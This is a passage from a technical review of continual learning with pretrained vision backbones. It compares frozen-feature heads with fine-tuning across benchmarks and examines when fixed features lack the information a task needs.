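| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 77.20 | 53.52 | 65.74 |
| DSDM | 76.0 | 63.3 | 57.61 |

They conclude that much of these methods' performance comes from the feature extractor. That is convincing for CIFAR-10 and CORe50. On CIFAR-100, DSDM scores ten points higher than class means, which is a real improvement, but a ridge head added about as much on a frozen ResNet-50 in the earlier comparison.

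Bayle and colleagues' own method, which stores compressed images, scored 63.99% on CIFAR-100 without any pretraining, matching DSDM. It uses about 83 megabytes, roughly half of it for the stored data. Memory and computation at test time can therefore make up for the lack of a pretrained ResNet-18, but neither method comes close to the accuracy of the frozen ViT-B/16.

*RanDumb* makes the test harder by adding one class at a time after the first two. On CIFAR-100 with a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet, L2P fell to 2.4%, while the LDA-like head on frozen features scored 84.5% and SLCA, which slowly trains the whole backbone, scored 86.3%. The experiments used each method's original settings, which its developers had chosen for larger tasks, so better settings might prevent some of the collapse. Still, matching the accuracy of class means in ten-task streams did not guarantee that L2P would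 work on smaller tasks.

Prabhu and colleagues asked whether a network without pretraining that sees each picture once learns better features than a random transformation provides. On CIFAR-100, their random features scored 28.6%, compared with 26.5% for PEC, the best earlier method in their main comparison, and 12.5% for a standard replay method with 500 stored pictures. The random features also scored higher on MNIST and mini-ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 they scored 55.6%, below PEC's 58.9%. A network trained only on 1,000 stored pictures reached 61.2% on CIFAR-10.

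These results show a weakness of online training, which gives the network too few updates to learn good features. Learned features can still be useful, since pretrained ones score three times as high on CIFAR-100. The results also show that a method can do well on a benchmark even if its feature learning contributes nothing.

A more recent control tests how much a method gains from training after its first session. In few-shot class-incremental learning, the first session has plenty of data and each later class comes with only a few images. In *Unlocking Prototype Potential*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) stopped training two prompt methods, ASP and SEC, after the first session and from then on only added class means for the new classes. On CUB, the fully trained versions were not substantially more accurate in the later sessions than the versions trained only in the first. A third method,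 TEEN, got worse with further training.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the good results of the prompt methods mainly to the pretrained backbone. They have a stake in this conclusion, since their own method keeps the backbone frozen and trains small corrections to the class averages. The control is still useful, because a final score alone cannot show whether the later sessions taught the model anything beyond new averages. With so few images per class, there may also be little to learn, so the result may not hold for streams with more data.

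### Classes the backbone has already seen

If a backbone has already trained on the classes in the stream, those classes are new only to the head. Galashov and colleagues' ImageNet results are an extreme example. The supervised backbone had already trained on all 1,000 classes with their labels, and it beat the self-supervised backbones by 7 to 10 points. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, it came last among the pretrained backbones. Galashov and colleagues suggest that supervised features do better on the ImageNet stream because it is closer to the pretraining data. But TinyImageNet's classes also come from ImageNet, so overlap alone cannot explain the ranking.

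The choice of ViT-B/16 weights has a similar effect. Prabhu and colleagues tested class means with weights from ImageNet-21K and with weights from ImageNet-1K, the usual 1,000-class version:

| Pretraining | CIFAR-100 | CUB | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K | 83.5 | 86.5 | 54.8 | 41.4 |
| ImageNet-1K | 78.3 | 84.8 | 62.5 | 44.3 |

The ImageNet-1K weights do better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, whose classes are all among the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K. The weights from the broader collection do better on the other two datasets. Training that concentrates on the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes could produce this pattern, although the two sets of weights may also differ in other ways.

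Kim, Ke and Liu (2022), in *A Multi-Head Model for Continual Learning via Out-of-Distribution Replay*, tried to remove the overlap by manually taking out 389 ImageNet classes that were similar or identical to classes in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. They then pretrained a small vision transformer, DeiT-S/16, on the remaining 611 classes.

Their method, MORE, keeps the pretrained weights fixed but trains adapters, and it protects the adapter weights that earlier tasks rely on. Each task gets its own head with an extra output for "none of these classes", which learns from up to 2,000 stored pictures of other tasks. At test time the heads compete, and the highest probability wins. All methods in this table use the same backbone, and DER++ is a replay method:

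| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 85.80 | 58.94 | 54.75 |
| DER++ | 84.63 | 69.73 | 54.20 |
| MORE | 89.16 | 70.23 | 63.06 |

With the overlapping classes removed, MORE scores 11 points above class means on CIFAR-100 and eight points above on TinyImageNet (split into ten tasks). Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that training adds considerably to a strong feature extractor. They may well be right, but class means are the weakest of the fixed heads. A ridge head on the DeiT features would be a fairer comparison, and it would not need to store 2,000 images. DER++ also stores images, but it beats class means on only one of the three datasets.

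Pretraining without overlapping classes still raised DER++'s average accuracy over five streams from 46.88% to 66.89%. When Kim and colleagues pretrained on only 200 of the 611 classes, MORE's accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped from 70.23% to 58.68%. The smaller set of classes also contained fewer images, as in the skin-disease study.

This experiment controls for overlap but does not measure its effect. Measuring it would require pretraining a second backbone on the same number of pictures from 611 classes that include the similar ones, then comparing the two backbones. Comparing the 58.94% with ViT-B/16's 83% would be misleading because ViT-B/16 is a larger network pretrained on far more data.

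Other researchers remove classes from the stream instead. Yang and colleagues dropped ten bird species from CUB because ImageNet also contains them, and they avoided TinyImageNet. This takes much less compute than pretraining a new backbone, but it removes only classes that appear in both datasets. A network that has learned to recognise a blue jay has probably also learned features that help with other birds.

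Galashov and colleagues prefer building benchmarks on which a linear head on frozen features fails, and they advise against weakening the pretraining to suit the benchmark. Networks pretrained on little data may behave differently from the large ones people use, so results about them might not transfer. Removing classes from the pretraining data is still useful for explaining an existing score, while a harder benchmark leaves a method more room to improve.

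### Different backbones, different rankings

Even with the simplest head and no possibility of forgetting, scores on CIFAR-100 vary by 30 points from one backbone to another:

| Backbone | Pretraining data | Class means on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet-1K | 53.5 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 611 ImageNet classes | 58.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K | 61.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 78.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K | 83.5 |

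The five scores come from four papers, and image preprocessing may differ between them, so small differences mean little. But the 30-point spread is larger than most differences between continual-learning methods, so a paper that introduces a new method together with a stronger backbone can report a large improvement that the method did not cause.

A larger network of the same family does not always improve accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' tests with the Gaussian-mixture head, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 57.2% with ResNet-18, 61.8% with ResNet-34 and 60.5% with ResNet-101. On CUB, accuracy rose with each larger network, from 54.9% to 56.5% to 59.2%.

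In *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Equally in Continual Learning?*, Lee, Zhong and Wang (2022) found that a better backbone helps some methods more than others, so a ranking of methods on one backbone may not hold on another. They tested a range of methods on CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks, showing each image once and letting the replay methods store 1,000 images. The methods they tested train the whole network, so the pretrained weights are only a starting point.

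| Method | From scratch | From a pretrained ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| SCR | 25.80 | 51.93 |
| iCaRL | 14.26 | 56.64 |
| GDumb | 9.80 | 46.76 |
| ER | 9.07 | 43.69 |
| LwF | 8.44 | 23.40 |
| A-GEM | 3.00 | 4.72 |

SCR leads iCaRL by more than 11 points when trained from scratch but trails it by almost five with pretraining. A-GEM, which restricts the direction of each update to protect old tasks, hardly benefits from pretraining. Lee and colleagues observe that methods that constrain training less tend to gain more from it. Kim and colleagues found a similar reversal. DER++ beat PASS by 14 points without pretraining, but PASS finished slightly ahead when both used the pretrained transformer.

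The gains in the table come partly from differences other than pretraining. The network trained from scratch was a narrower version of ResNet-18 and took CIFAR images at their original size, while the pretrained network took enlarged ones. These differences affect all the methods, so the reversal still shows that a ranking from one setup may not hold in another. The ranking did not reverse on CUB, where SCR stayed ahead of iCaRL with pretraining, by 43.03% to 39.95%.

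Lee and colleagues included mini-ImageNet to test the effect of overlap, since all its classes come from ImageNet. Pretraining raised iCaRL's accuracy by 61 points on mini-ImageNet, compared with 42 on CIFAR-100, and ER's by 48, compared with 35. GDumb, which trains only at the end and only on its 1,000 stored pictures, gained slightly less on mini-ImageNet than on CIFAR-100. How much a method benefits from overlap therefore depends partly on how it uses the data.

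The way the backbone was pretrained also matters, and differently for different methods. These are results on CIFAR-100 for ResNet-50 with weights from ImageNet labels, from CLIP (which learned from pairs of images and text) and from three self-supervised methods:

| Pretraining of ResNet-50 | iCaRL | GDumb |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 59.20 | 57.37 |
| CLIP | 26.05 | 55.10 |
| Barlow Twins | 40.77 | 31.56 |
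| SimCLR | 33.76 | 24.63 |
| SwAV | 24.29 | 20.95 |

Switching from ImageNet labels to CLIP lowers GDumb's accuracy by about two points and iCaRL's by 33, though iCaRL's results with CLIP varied widely between runs. The self-supervised weights do much worse than the supervised ones here, whereas Galashov and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-100 with frozen backbones. The two studies used different self-supervised methods and different streams. It also seems plausible that features can work well frozen but be a poor starting point for brief supervised training. Either way, a backbone that works well frozen is not necessarily the best one to fine-tune.

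### What a high score is evidence for

Everyone in this debate considers it legitimate to use pretrained knowledge. Someone who needs to recognise birds has no reason to care whether the accuracy came from ImageNet or from the stream. Prabhu and colleagues, whose results are among the least favourable to existing methods, say that practitioners should start from strong pretrained models when they roughly know what data to expect. Lee and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should develop new methods on pretrained models from the outset, because people will use the methods that way. Kim and colleagues compare pretraining to the visual feature detectors that humans are born with, which evolved over millions of years.

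A report that a system recognises 92% of the pictures after ten tasks can be true and useful however the system achieved it, but a claim that a method reduces forgetting or learns new features from the stream needs a comparison in which the backbone stays the same. On CIFAR-100, McDonnell and colleagues list L2P at 84.6% and SLCA at 91.5%. Both look like improvements over class means, but RanPAC's head on frozen features scores 89.0%, which puts L2P 4.4 points behind and SLCA 2.5 points ahead. On Stanford Cars, SLCA's 67.7% is only 0.6 points above the frozen reference, although joint fine-tuning shows that another 16 points are possible.

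A method can beat the best head on a frozen pretrained backbone without learning any features after the first task. RanPAC's lead over that baseline comes entirely from adapting the backbone on the first task, after which it updates only the running totals used to fit its head. To show that learning features on later tasks helps, a method would have to beat a copy of itself whose backbone stopped training after the first task, with the same head fitted to both.

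## Data for which the fixed features do not suffice

Most of the streams described so far consist of everyday photographs, which suit backbones pretrained on everyday photographs. On other data, the features may lack what the task needs. A head receives only the feature vector, so if two pictures have the same vector, every head gives them the same label:

$$\varphi(x_1)=\varphi(x_2)\;\Rightarrow\;g(\varphi(x_1))=g(\varphi(x_2))$$

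Suppose a stream contains equal numbers of fox and jackal pictures, and 30% of the pictures of each animal have feature vectors that occur just as often for the other animal. Even the best possible head gets half of those pictures wrong, so no head can exceed 85% accuracy. Extra layers in the head, replay or more labelled pictures would not raise this limit.

Exact matches are rare in practice. More often, two classes differ by much less than pictures within the same class do, or they differ in a way that a linear boundary cannot capture. A low score can therefore mean either that the backbone has discarded the information or that the features still contain it but a small head cannot use it. A better head can help only in the second case.

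### A backbone that ignores position

A convolutional network slides the same filters over the whole picture, and ResNet-50 then averages each filter's responses over all locations. The average records how strongly a pattern appears but largely loses where it appears.

Suppose a row of ten pixels has nine 0s and one 1. A filter adds each pixel to its two neighbours, and the network averages the ten results. If the bright pixel is anywhere but the two ends, three results are 1 and the average is 0.3, so no head can tell these positions apart. If it is at an end, the filter reaches past the edge, where the network fills in zeros, so only two results are 1 and the average is 0.2. Applying the same filter a second time gives averages of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 for a bright pixel in the first, second and third places. Each extra layer carries the effect of the edge one pixel further in.

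Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) found in *Position, Padding and Predictions* that real convolutional networks also encode position because of the zero padding at their edges, and that networks without padding cannot encode it. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that some of this information remains after global average pooling because different channels encode different positions.

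Pretraining can further reduce the information about position in the features. Many self-supervised methods train the network to produce similar features for two altered copies of a picture. The network learns to ignore position when the copies are different crops, and colour when they differ in colour. Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, pretrained three ResNet-50 backbones on ImageNet with different alterations, froze them and fitted linear heads. The table gives accuracy on a flower dataset and the $R^2$ for locating landmarks on faces, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

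| Pretraining | Flowers (accuracy) | Face landmarks ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour changes and blur | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| All of these | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Supervised | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| None (random weights) | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The supervised backbone is the best of the five on flowers, but on face landmarks it does no better than random weights. A high score on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of a high score on another, even with the same sort of picture.

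The backbone trained on crops and flips had kept some information about position. In a test with rendered objects, Ericsson and Gouk recovered the objects' positions from its features with an $R^2$ between 0.84 and 0.91, using kernel ridge regression, which can fit curved relationships. The better result is not due to the head alone, because the pictures also differ from the faces. Kernel ridge regression did much worse at recovering the colour of the spotlight from the backbone that had learned to ignore colour, with an $R^2$ of only 0.22.

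Joining the feature vectors of the three self-supervised backbones gave 0.81 on flowers and 0.65 on landmarks, close to the best single self-supervised backbone on each. All three backbones stay frozen, so the joined vector for a picture never changes and an order-free head can use it. Joining them requires three forward passes per picture and a covariance matrix nine times as large.

### Information lost just before the head

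A vision transformer keeps a separate vector for each image patch until the end, when it usually condenses them into one. This averaging step can hide information that the backbone has already computed. In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) kept the SigLIP image encoder frozen and changed only how they combined the patch vectors.

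Their pictures showed one small target among 10 to 50 other objects, and the classifier had to name the target's colour and shape, such as "red triangle". Some of the other objects shared the target's colour and others shared its shape, so detecting red somewhere and a triangle somewhere was not enough to identify the target. The researchers also made an altered copy of each picture with a different correct answer, and counted a success only if the classifier got both right. With six possible answers, guessing succeeds 1 time in 36, or 2.8%.

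| What the classifier receives | Both pictures right |
|---|---|
| One vector for the whole picture | at most 3.5% |
| Patch vectors weighted by a learned query | 93.5% |
| Patch vectors from the target's true location | 99.3% |

When the target appeared alone, the single vector worked almost perfectly. It failed in crowded pictures because averaging over all the patches diluted the target's effect. If changing the target affects $M$ of $N$ patches, the average moves by only $M/N$ of the change in those patches, which is 0.35% for 2 patches out of 576. Differences among the other objects move the average much more.

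The gain was smaller on photographs with questions about one of two similar objects. With the weighted patches, the classifier answered both questions in a pair correctly 17% of the time, compared with about 4% with the single vector. Even when it received the object's location, which identified the right patches, it answered both correctly only 33% of the time.

A learner can use the patch vectors without changing the backbone, but it has to train the query that weights them. Training the query by gradient descent on a stream can cause forgetting, just as training a head this way can.

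### Four tasks with an ImageNet backbone

Galashov and colleagues ran their class-incremental and task-incremental tests on images similar to those in ImageNet. They also tested their ReLICv2 backbone on four tasks that differ from ImageNet to varying degrees. The Oxford-IIIT Pets task is to identify the breed of a cat or dog, and the DM-Lab task uses scenes from a simulated 3D environment. The other two tasks use d-Sprites, a dataset of simple white shapes on a black background. One is to predict a shape's orientation, and the other is to predict its position.

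Each task had 1,000 labelled pictures, 800 for training and 200 for choosing settings. Pretraining usually helped, but a network trained from scratch did better on the d-Sprites position task. Galashov and colleagues conclude that a continual learner may sometimes have to overcome interference from unsuitable features. They cropped the training pictures at random, which suits the position task poorly because a crop moves the shape within the frame without changing its label.

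They published these results only as a chart. Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022), in *Head2Toe*, report percentage accuracies for the same four tasks, also with 1,000 pictures each, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels. Their method keeps the backbone frozen but trains a linear head on features from all its layers.

| Task | Linear head | Head2Toe | From scratch | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
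| Pets | 87.4 | 87.6 | 13.3 | 79.1 |
| DM-Lab | 36.0 | 43.9 | 35.8 | 46.3 |
| d-Sprites orientation | 37.0 | 51.1 | 37.3 | 47.1 |
| d-Sprites position | 40.4 | 64.9 | 87.9 | 94.8 |

On Pets, the frozen features beat both fine-tuning and training from scratch. On position, a linear head on the frozen features trails a network trained from scratch by 47.5 points. Fine-tuning does best on position, so the pretrained weights were a good starting point even though the final features were not good enough.

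Evci and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning mostly brings out features that earlier layers already compute. If the weights change only a little, from $w$ to $w^*$, the network's new output is approximately

$$F(x;w^*)\approx F(x;w)+\sum_i c_{i}(x)\,h_i(x)$$

where the sum runs over the hidden units in all layers, $h_i$ is a unit's activation and $c_i$ depends on the weight changes. If $c_i$ varies little from picture to picture, a linear head that reads all the layers can imitate fine-tuning.

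Reading the earlier layers closed 91% of the gap between the linear head and fine-tuning on house numbers, where the linear head scored 47.5%, Head2Toe 84.1% and fine-tuning 87.8%. On d-Sprites position, it closed only 45% of the gap. Closing the remaining 30 points may require features that no layer provides, or a finer record of location, since Head2Toe averages over regions of the picture to limit the number of features.

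Head2Toe can't be applied directly to a stream. It uses labelled data from the task to select a few thousand features from more than a million. A selection made for one task usually did worse on another, and the later tasks in a stream are not known in advance. It would be simpler to add all the features of one earlier layer. If that added 2,048 features, the matrix $G$ of a ridge head would grow from 17 to 67 megabytes.

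Later work on vision transformers also finds useful information outside the usual output. *Vertical Fusion* (2026) fitted a separate linear probe to each of the 12 layers of a frozen DINOv2. Depending on the dataset, at least one earlier probe was right on 18% to 76% of the pictures that the last layer's probe got wrong. These figures overstate what a real head could gain, because some of the eleven extra predictions will be right by chance, and the head would have to select the right probe for each picture. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) avoids this problem by reading the features from one fixed alternative place. This improved most of its results, and for vision models the gain was larger when the new data was harder to transfer to.

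### Noise images and a random rule

To build the counterexample mentioned earlier, Bayle and colleagues drew a 32-by-32 pattern of random numbers and copied it into the three colour channels, which gives a vector $v$ with 3,072 entries. They then generated 50,000 pictures of pure noise and labelled each one by a simple rule:

$$y(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v\cdot x>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

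The rule is a flat boundary, or hyperplane, in pixel space, so a linear classifier on the pixels could in principle be perfect. The researchers used 40,000 pictures for training and the rest for testing. Both a logistic regression and a convolutional network learned to classify the pictures from their pixels.

They then enlarged the pictures to 224 by 224 pixels and passed them through a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Neither a one-layer nor a two-layer head could learn the task from the resulting features. The two-layer head, described in their appendix, had 256 hidden units, and its accuracy stayed close to chance (50%) on both the training and the test pictures. Every training pass covered all the training data rather than a stream, so forgetting cannot explain the failure.

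Some loss is unavoidable when 512 features replace 3,072 pixel values. Suppose the features were 512 linear measurements of the pixels, chosen at random without knowledge of $v$. The best score computed from them would have a correlation of about $\rho=\sqrt{512/3072}=0.41$ with $v\cdot x$, and it would predict the label with accuracy

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}\approx 63\%$$

The ResNet-18 features did worse than that, so their small number does not fully explain the result. The averaging at the end does not fully explain it either, because the convolutional network that succeeded also averages its responses into 512 features, though it had the advantage of learning those features for this task.

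A more likely reason is that the rule depends on details that a recognition network learns to ignore. Shifting a noise picture sideways by one pixel is as likely to change its label as not, but a photograph of a fox still shows a fox after the same shift. A network trained on photographs probably represents all these noise pictures as the same texture.

Bayle and colleagues conclude that much of the information about the classes is lost during feature extraction. The experiment does not quite prove this. A small nonlinear head on the single SigLIP vector also stayed near chance, although the backbone's patch vectors contained the answer. A kernel head on the ResNet-18 features, or a head on its earlier layers, might have recovered some of the class information. The practical result is still the same for someone who plans to use a small head on the final features.

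The bigger objection is that no natural task looks like this. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and small shifts rarely change what a picture shows. Bayle and colleagues accept that real pictures have these regularities and that a pretrained ResNet captures them. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of how often frozen features will fail on real data.

Bayle and colleagues make the narrower claim that one counterexample is enough to show that methods such as streaming LDA cannot handle everything. The usual benchmarks cannot expose this "hidden assumption" about future classes, because splitting one dataset into tasks produces tasks of the same kind. They knew of no continual-learning study in which the data changed drastically between tasks. Their argument is sound even if noise pictures never occur in practice.

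The paper's own method, which stores compressed pictures, avoids this assumption and could learn the noise task. However, it detected no redundancy in the noise and so discarded no patches. The storage it saves on photographs therefore also depends on regularities in the data.

### Medical, satellite and microscope pictures

Real data falls between pet photographs and random noise, and how unusual a picture looks is a poor guide to whether frozen features will work. Evci and colleagues' results include satellite pictures, microscope slides of lymph-node tissue, and computer-generated scenes in which the task is to judge an object's distance:

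| Task | Linear head | From scratch | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides (Camelyon) | 83.2 | 73.5 | 82.0 |
| Satellite, land use (EuroSAT) | 92.4 | 84.8 | 92.5 |
| Satellite, scenes (RESISC45) | 73.3 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 47.5 | 59.3 | 87.8 |
| Distance in rendered scenes (Clevr) | 39.9 | 54.8 | 63.7 |

The linear head matches fine-tuning on tissue slides, which look nothing like ImageNet pictures, but fails on house numbers, which are ordinary photographs. This may be because tissue and land use can be recognised by texture, which ImageNet features describe well, while reading a digit or judging a distance depends on details that object recognition can ignore. Fine-tuning also had only 1,000 pictures per task to learn from, and with more it might have beaten the linear head where the two now match.

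On satellite scenes, freezing can even be the better choice. *Do Satellite Tasks Need Special Pretraining?* (2025) trained on RESISC45 and tested at the original resolution and at lower ones. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| RESISC45 | Original | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 94.6 | 92.2 | 66.5 | 25.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 93.4 | 84.3 | 47.4 | 18.7 |

The frozen backbone leads throughout, but it loses almost 70 points at the lowest resolution, where the images no longer contain some of the detail. On another satellite dataset, UC Merced, full fine-tuning did better at low resolutions, so the frozen backbone's advantage depends on the data.

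Satellites also differ in the wavelength bands they record, so a stream could change when a new sensor comes into use. *GeoCrossBench* (2025) compared frozen and fully fine-tuned versions of 14 models. Fine-tuning improved every model when the test images included the bands used in training. When the training and test bands did not overlap, the frozen version did better for five of the 14. The paper suggests that fine-tuning may have made the models forget what they had learned about the other bands.

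Pretraining on a domain closer to the target data sometimes helps a lot. *QINA* (2026) compared two frozen ResNets on breast ultrasound, one pretrained on ImageNet and the other adapted to fetal ultrasound. The adapted network did significantly better, although fetal and breast tumour images have little in common besides the type of scanner. The paper concludes that poorly matched features were a bigger problem than the size of the head. Similarly, in the skin-disease streams of Yang and colleagues, pretraining on other skin diseases accounted for most of the accuracy.

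Pretraining on a closer domain does not always give better results, however. *FROST* (2026) segments satellite images using frozen features and one labelled example. At both model sizes tested, the overlap between predicted and true regions was about 14 points higher with DINOv3 pretrained on general images than with a version pretrained on satellite images. The experiments kept all other settings at their defaults, which may suit the general version better, but a gap this large at two sizes is unlikely to come from settings alone.

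The breadth of the pretraining data may matter more than its similarity to the task. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers retrained CLIP on natural images alone. Its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images dropped to about that of models trained only on ImageNet. Much of CLIP's robustness therefore seems to come from the sketches, diagrams and other kinds of images in its original pretraining data.

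*ReMaD* (2026) reports that CLIP models classified microscope images from the MIDOG dataset with only 22% to 32% accuracy when they matched each image to a caption naming its class. This test used no trained head, so the models may have had adequate visual features but not learned the class names. A linear probe would help to distinguish this from a lack of visual features.

Few of these experiments use a stream, though this hardly matters for heads that don't depend on the order of the data. Streams that mix very different tasks are still rare. *Few-Shot Continual Learning for 3D Brain MRI with Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) uses a stream of two tasks, outlining tumours and estimating a person's age from a brain scan. It gives each task its own adapter and head on a frozen backbone, so the task must be known at test time.

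### Flaws that every head inherits

A backbone can also pass on information that a head should not use. *What DINO saw* (2026) shows that a linear probe can read a patch's position from DINOv2's features. A patch classifier can then learn position as a shortcut. If the wildlife camera's foxes always walk along the bottom of the frame, a head may learn to treat that position as evidence of a fox.

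Bayle and colleagues describe a similar shortcut, in which a network separates birds from cars by the sky behind the birds. They also trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, first alongside birds and then alongside frogs, and found that it relied on different parts of the aeroplane pictures each time. What a backbone encodes about a class therefore depends partly on which other classes it had to separate during pretraining.

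A head can correct some of these flaws. If separate features represent the sky and the bird, and the stream includes birds on the ground, a ridge head can learn to give the sky little weight. No weights can separate the two if the backbone has merged them into the same features. Even with separate features, a stream in which every bird has sky behind it does not train the head to rely less on the sky.

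Fixed features can also lack the information needed to detect inputs from outside the stream. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) argues that a network trained on a single domain discards features that identify the domain, because they never help it tell the classes apart. A backbone trained only on chest X-rays might therefore give a holiday photograph a feature vector like that of a lung, and the head would return a diagnosis. One of the ResNets tested accepted 32.9% of out-of-domain images at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-domain ones.

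The paper adds that fine-tuning a broadly pretrained network on a single domain brings the problem back, so adapting a backbone before freezing it can improve accuracy but also make odd inputs harder to detect. Without this fine-tuning, the network keeps the features that identify the domain but may lack the ones that separate similar classes within it.

An attacker can exploit the limit described at the start of this section, because small, chosen changes to the pixels can move a network's features a long way. If an attacker alters a picture of a wolf until its feature vector equals that of a fox, every head on that backbone gives both pictures the same label, even a head trained later on more wolves and foxes. The attacker does not need to know the head, and many backbones are public, so anyone can search for such changes. An exact match is the extreme case. If the match is only partial,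 a head with wide margins may still label the altered picture correctly.

### Finding out whether the features are the problem

The most useful check is a linear probe fitted to all the stream's data at once. It cannot forget, so if it scores poorly too, better protection against forgetting will not help much. Further comparisons narrow down the cause:

| Comparison | What a large gap suggests |
|---|---|
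| Stream-trained head and the same head fitted jointly | The head forgets |
| Class means and a joint linear probe | The head uses the features badly |
| Linear probe and a kernel or multi-layer head | The information is there, but not in linear form |
| Final features and earlier layers or patch vectors | The last steps of the backbone hide it |
| Best head on the frozen backbone and joint fine-tuning | The backbone limits accuracy |

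On Stanford Cars, both the head and the backbone limited accuracy. Letting the head read earlier layers removed most of the shortfall on house numbers, but left a shortfall of 30 points on d-Sprites position.

A linear probe's poor accuracy is evidence against the features only if another model succeeds on the same data, because otherwise the labels may be wrong or the images may not contain the answer. Evci and colleagues compare against a network trained from scratch and define domain affinity as the linear head's accuracy minus that network's accuracy. It is +74 points for Pets, close to zero for DM-Lab and −47.5 for d-Sprites position. A clearly negative value is strong evidence that the final features are unsuitable, but a positive value is weaker evidence that they suffice, because a network trained from scratch on 1,000 images may perform poorly.

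Too little data can also make good features look poor. If the probe's accuracy is still rising as the number of training pictures grows, more labels may be enough. If it has levelled off at a low value on both the training and test pictures, as in the noise experiment, more labels will not help that head.

Low scores are also easier to interpret when compared with what a probe would get by chance. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) fits probes to 14 frozen image encoders, then retrains each probe 1,000 times with the answers shuffled. A real score should exceed at least 95% of the shuffled ones. The paper notes that a score near the shuffled ones shows "limited recovery", and that the information may still be present. These probes read an average over patches, and averaging hid the answer in the experiment with small coloured shapes. It is therefore worth fitting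 another probe to the patch vectors before giving up on a frozen backbone.

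## What is gained and lost by letting the backbone change

If the features lack information needed to learn from a stream, the learner has to change the backbone. From least to most change, it can adapt the backbone on the first batch of data and then freeze it, keep adding small trainable modules, slowly fine-tune all the weights, or continue pretraining the whole network on large new datasets. Larger changes give the features more room to improve, but they usually also change the feature vectors of old images from those the learner used when it learned their classes.

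### Why stored statistics go out of date

A class-mean head stores averages computed with the backbone as it was when the pictures arrived. Suppose the learner stores averages for foxes and deer in the first month, then trains the backbone on wolves in the second, and this training shifts every feature vector by 3 in the first coordinate.

| Animal | Stored average | True average after the shift |
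|---|---|---|
| Fox | (2, 1) | (5, 1) |
| Deer | (2, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Wolf | (7, 1) | (7, 1) |

A typical fox picture now lies at (5, 1), which is 3 from the stored fox average but only 2 from the wolf average, so the head classifies it as a wolf. The head still classifies a typical deer picture correctly, because that picture is 3 from the stored deer average and about 4.5 from the wolf average. The new features separate foxes from deer exactly as well as the old ones did. Recomputing the fox average would remove the error, but the fox pictures are no longer available.

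The head misclassifies some foxes even after a smaller shift. After a shift of $d$, foxes centre on $2+d$ and wolves on $4+d$ in the first coordinate, so the boundary should lie at $3+d$. The head places it at $3+d/2$, midway between the stored fox centre, $2$, and the new wolf centre, $4+d$. The boundary has moved only half as far as the features, so the head labels every fox between $3+d/2$ and $3+d$ as a wolf.

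LDA and ridge heads have the same problem with their shared matrices. If training rotates or stretches the features, a stored covariance matrix describes the wrong directions.

A learner can try to estimate the drift by passing the new wolf pictures through the backbone before and after training and measuring how far their features moved. It then moves the old averages by the same amount. In the example this correction is exact, because every animal's features moved equally. If the wolf features had moved by only 0.5, the corrected fox average would be (2.5, 1), and the head would still classify a typical fox as a wolf.

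Panos and colleagues tested a method of this kind, E-EWC+SDC, which also penalises changes to important weights. On CIFAR-100 it reached 32.4%, while LDA on the same backbone, kept frozen, reached 68.2%. Over seven datasets, E-EWC+SDC averaged 23.3 points below the frozen backbone.

### Adapting on the first batch only

First-session adaptation avoids stale statistics, but the features may fit the first few classes too closely. Panos and colleagues measured this using an LDA head on EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. Final accuracies are in per cent, and the last column is for FiLM layers trained on all the data at once.

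| Dataset | Frozen | Whole backbone, first batch | FiLM layers, first batch | FiLM layers, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 68.2 | 62.8 | 73.8 | 78.2 |
| House numbers | 39.9 | 71.3 | 75.9 | 93.1 |
| d-Sprites position | 20.6 | 91.5 | 76.9 | 98.5 |
| Aircraft models | 41.3 | 50.8 | 55.9 | 67.5 |
| Car models | 43.3 | 50.3 | 55.9 | 67.3 |

Training the whole backbone on the first batch of CIFAR-100, which contained ten classes, lowered the final accuracy by 5.4 points, while training only the FiLM layers, about 20,500 parameters, raised it by 5.6. Adapting the whole backbone worked best on d-Sprites position, where the frozen features fail badly. The first batch of d-Sprites was large and covered a quarter of the classes.

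Across all seven datasets, FiLM layers trained on the first batch gained 19.9 points over the frozen backbone. Training them on all the data would have gained another 10.7 points, which is roughly the most that further training of the same layers could add.

Whether adapting the whole backbone helps or harms can depend on the size of the first batch. In another test on CIFAR-100, the first batch held 50 to 60% of the classes, and each later class had only a few images. In this test, adapting the whole backbone raised accuracy from 55.2% to 66.1%, close to the 67.0% reached by offline training.

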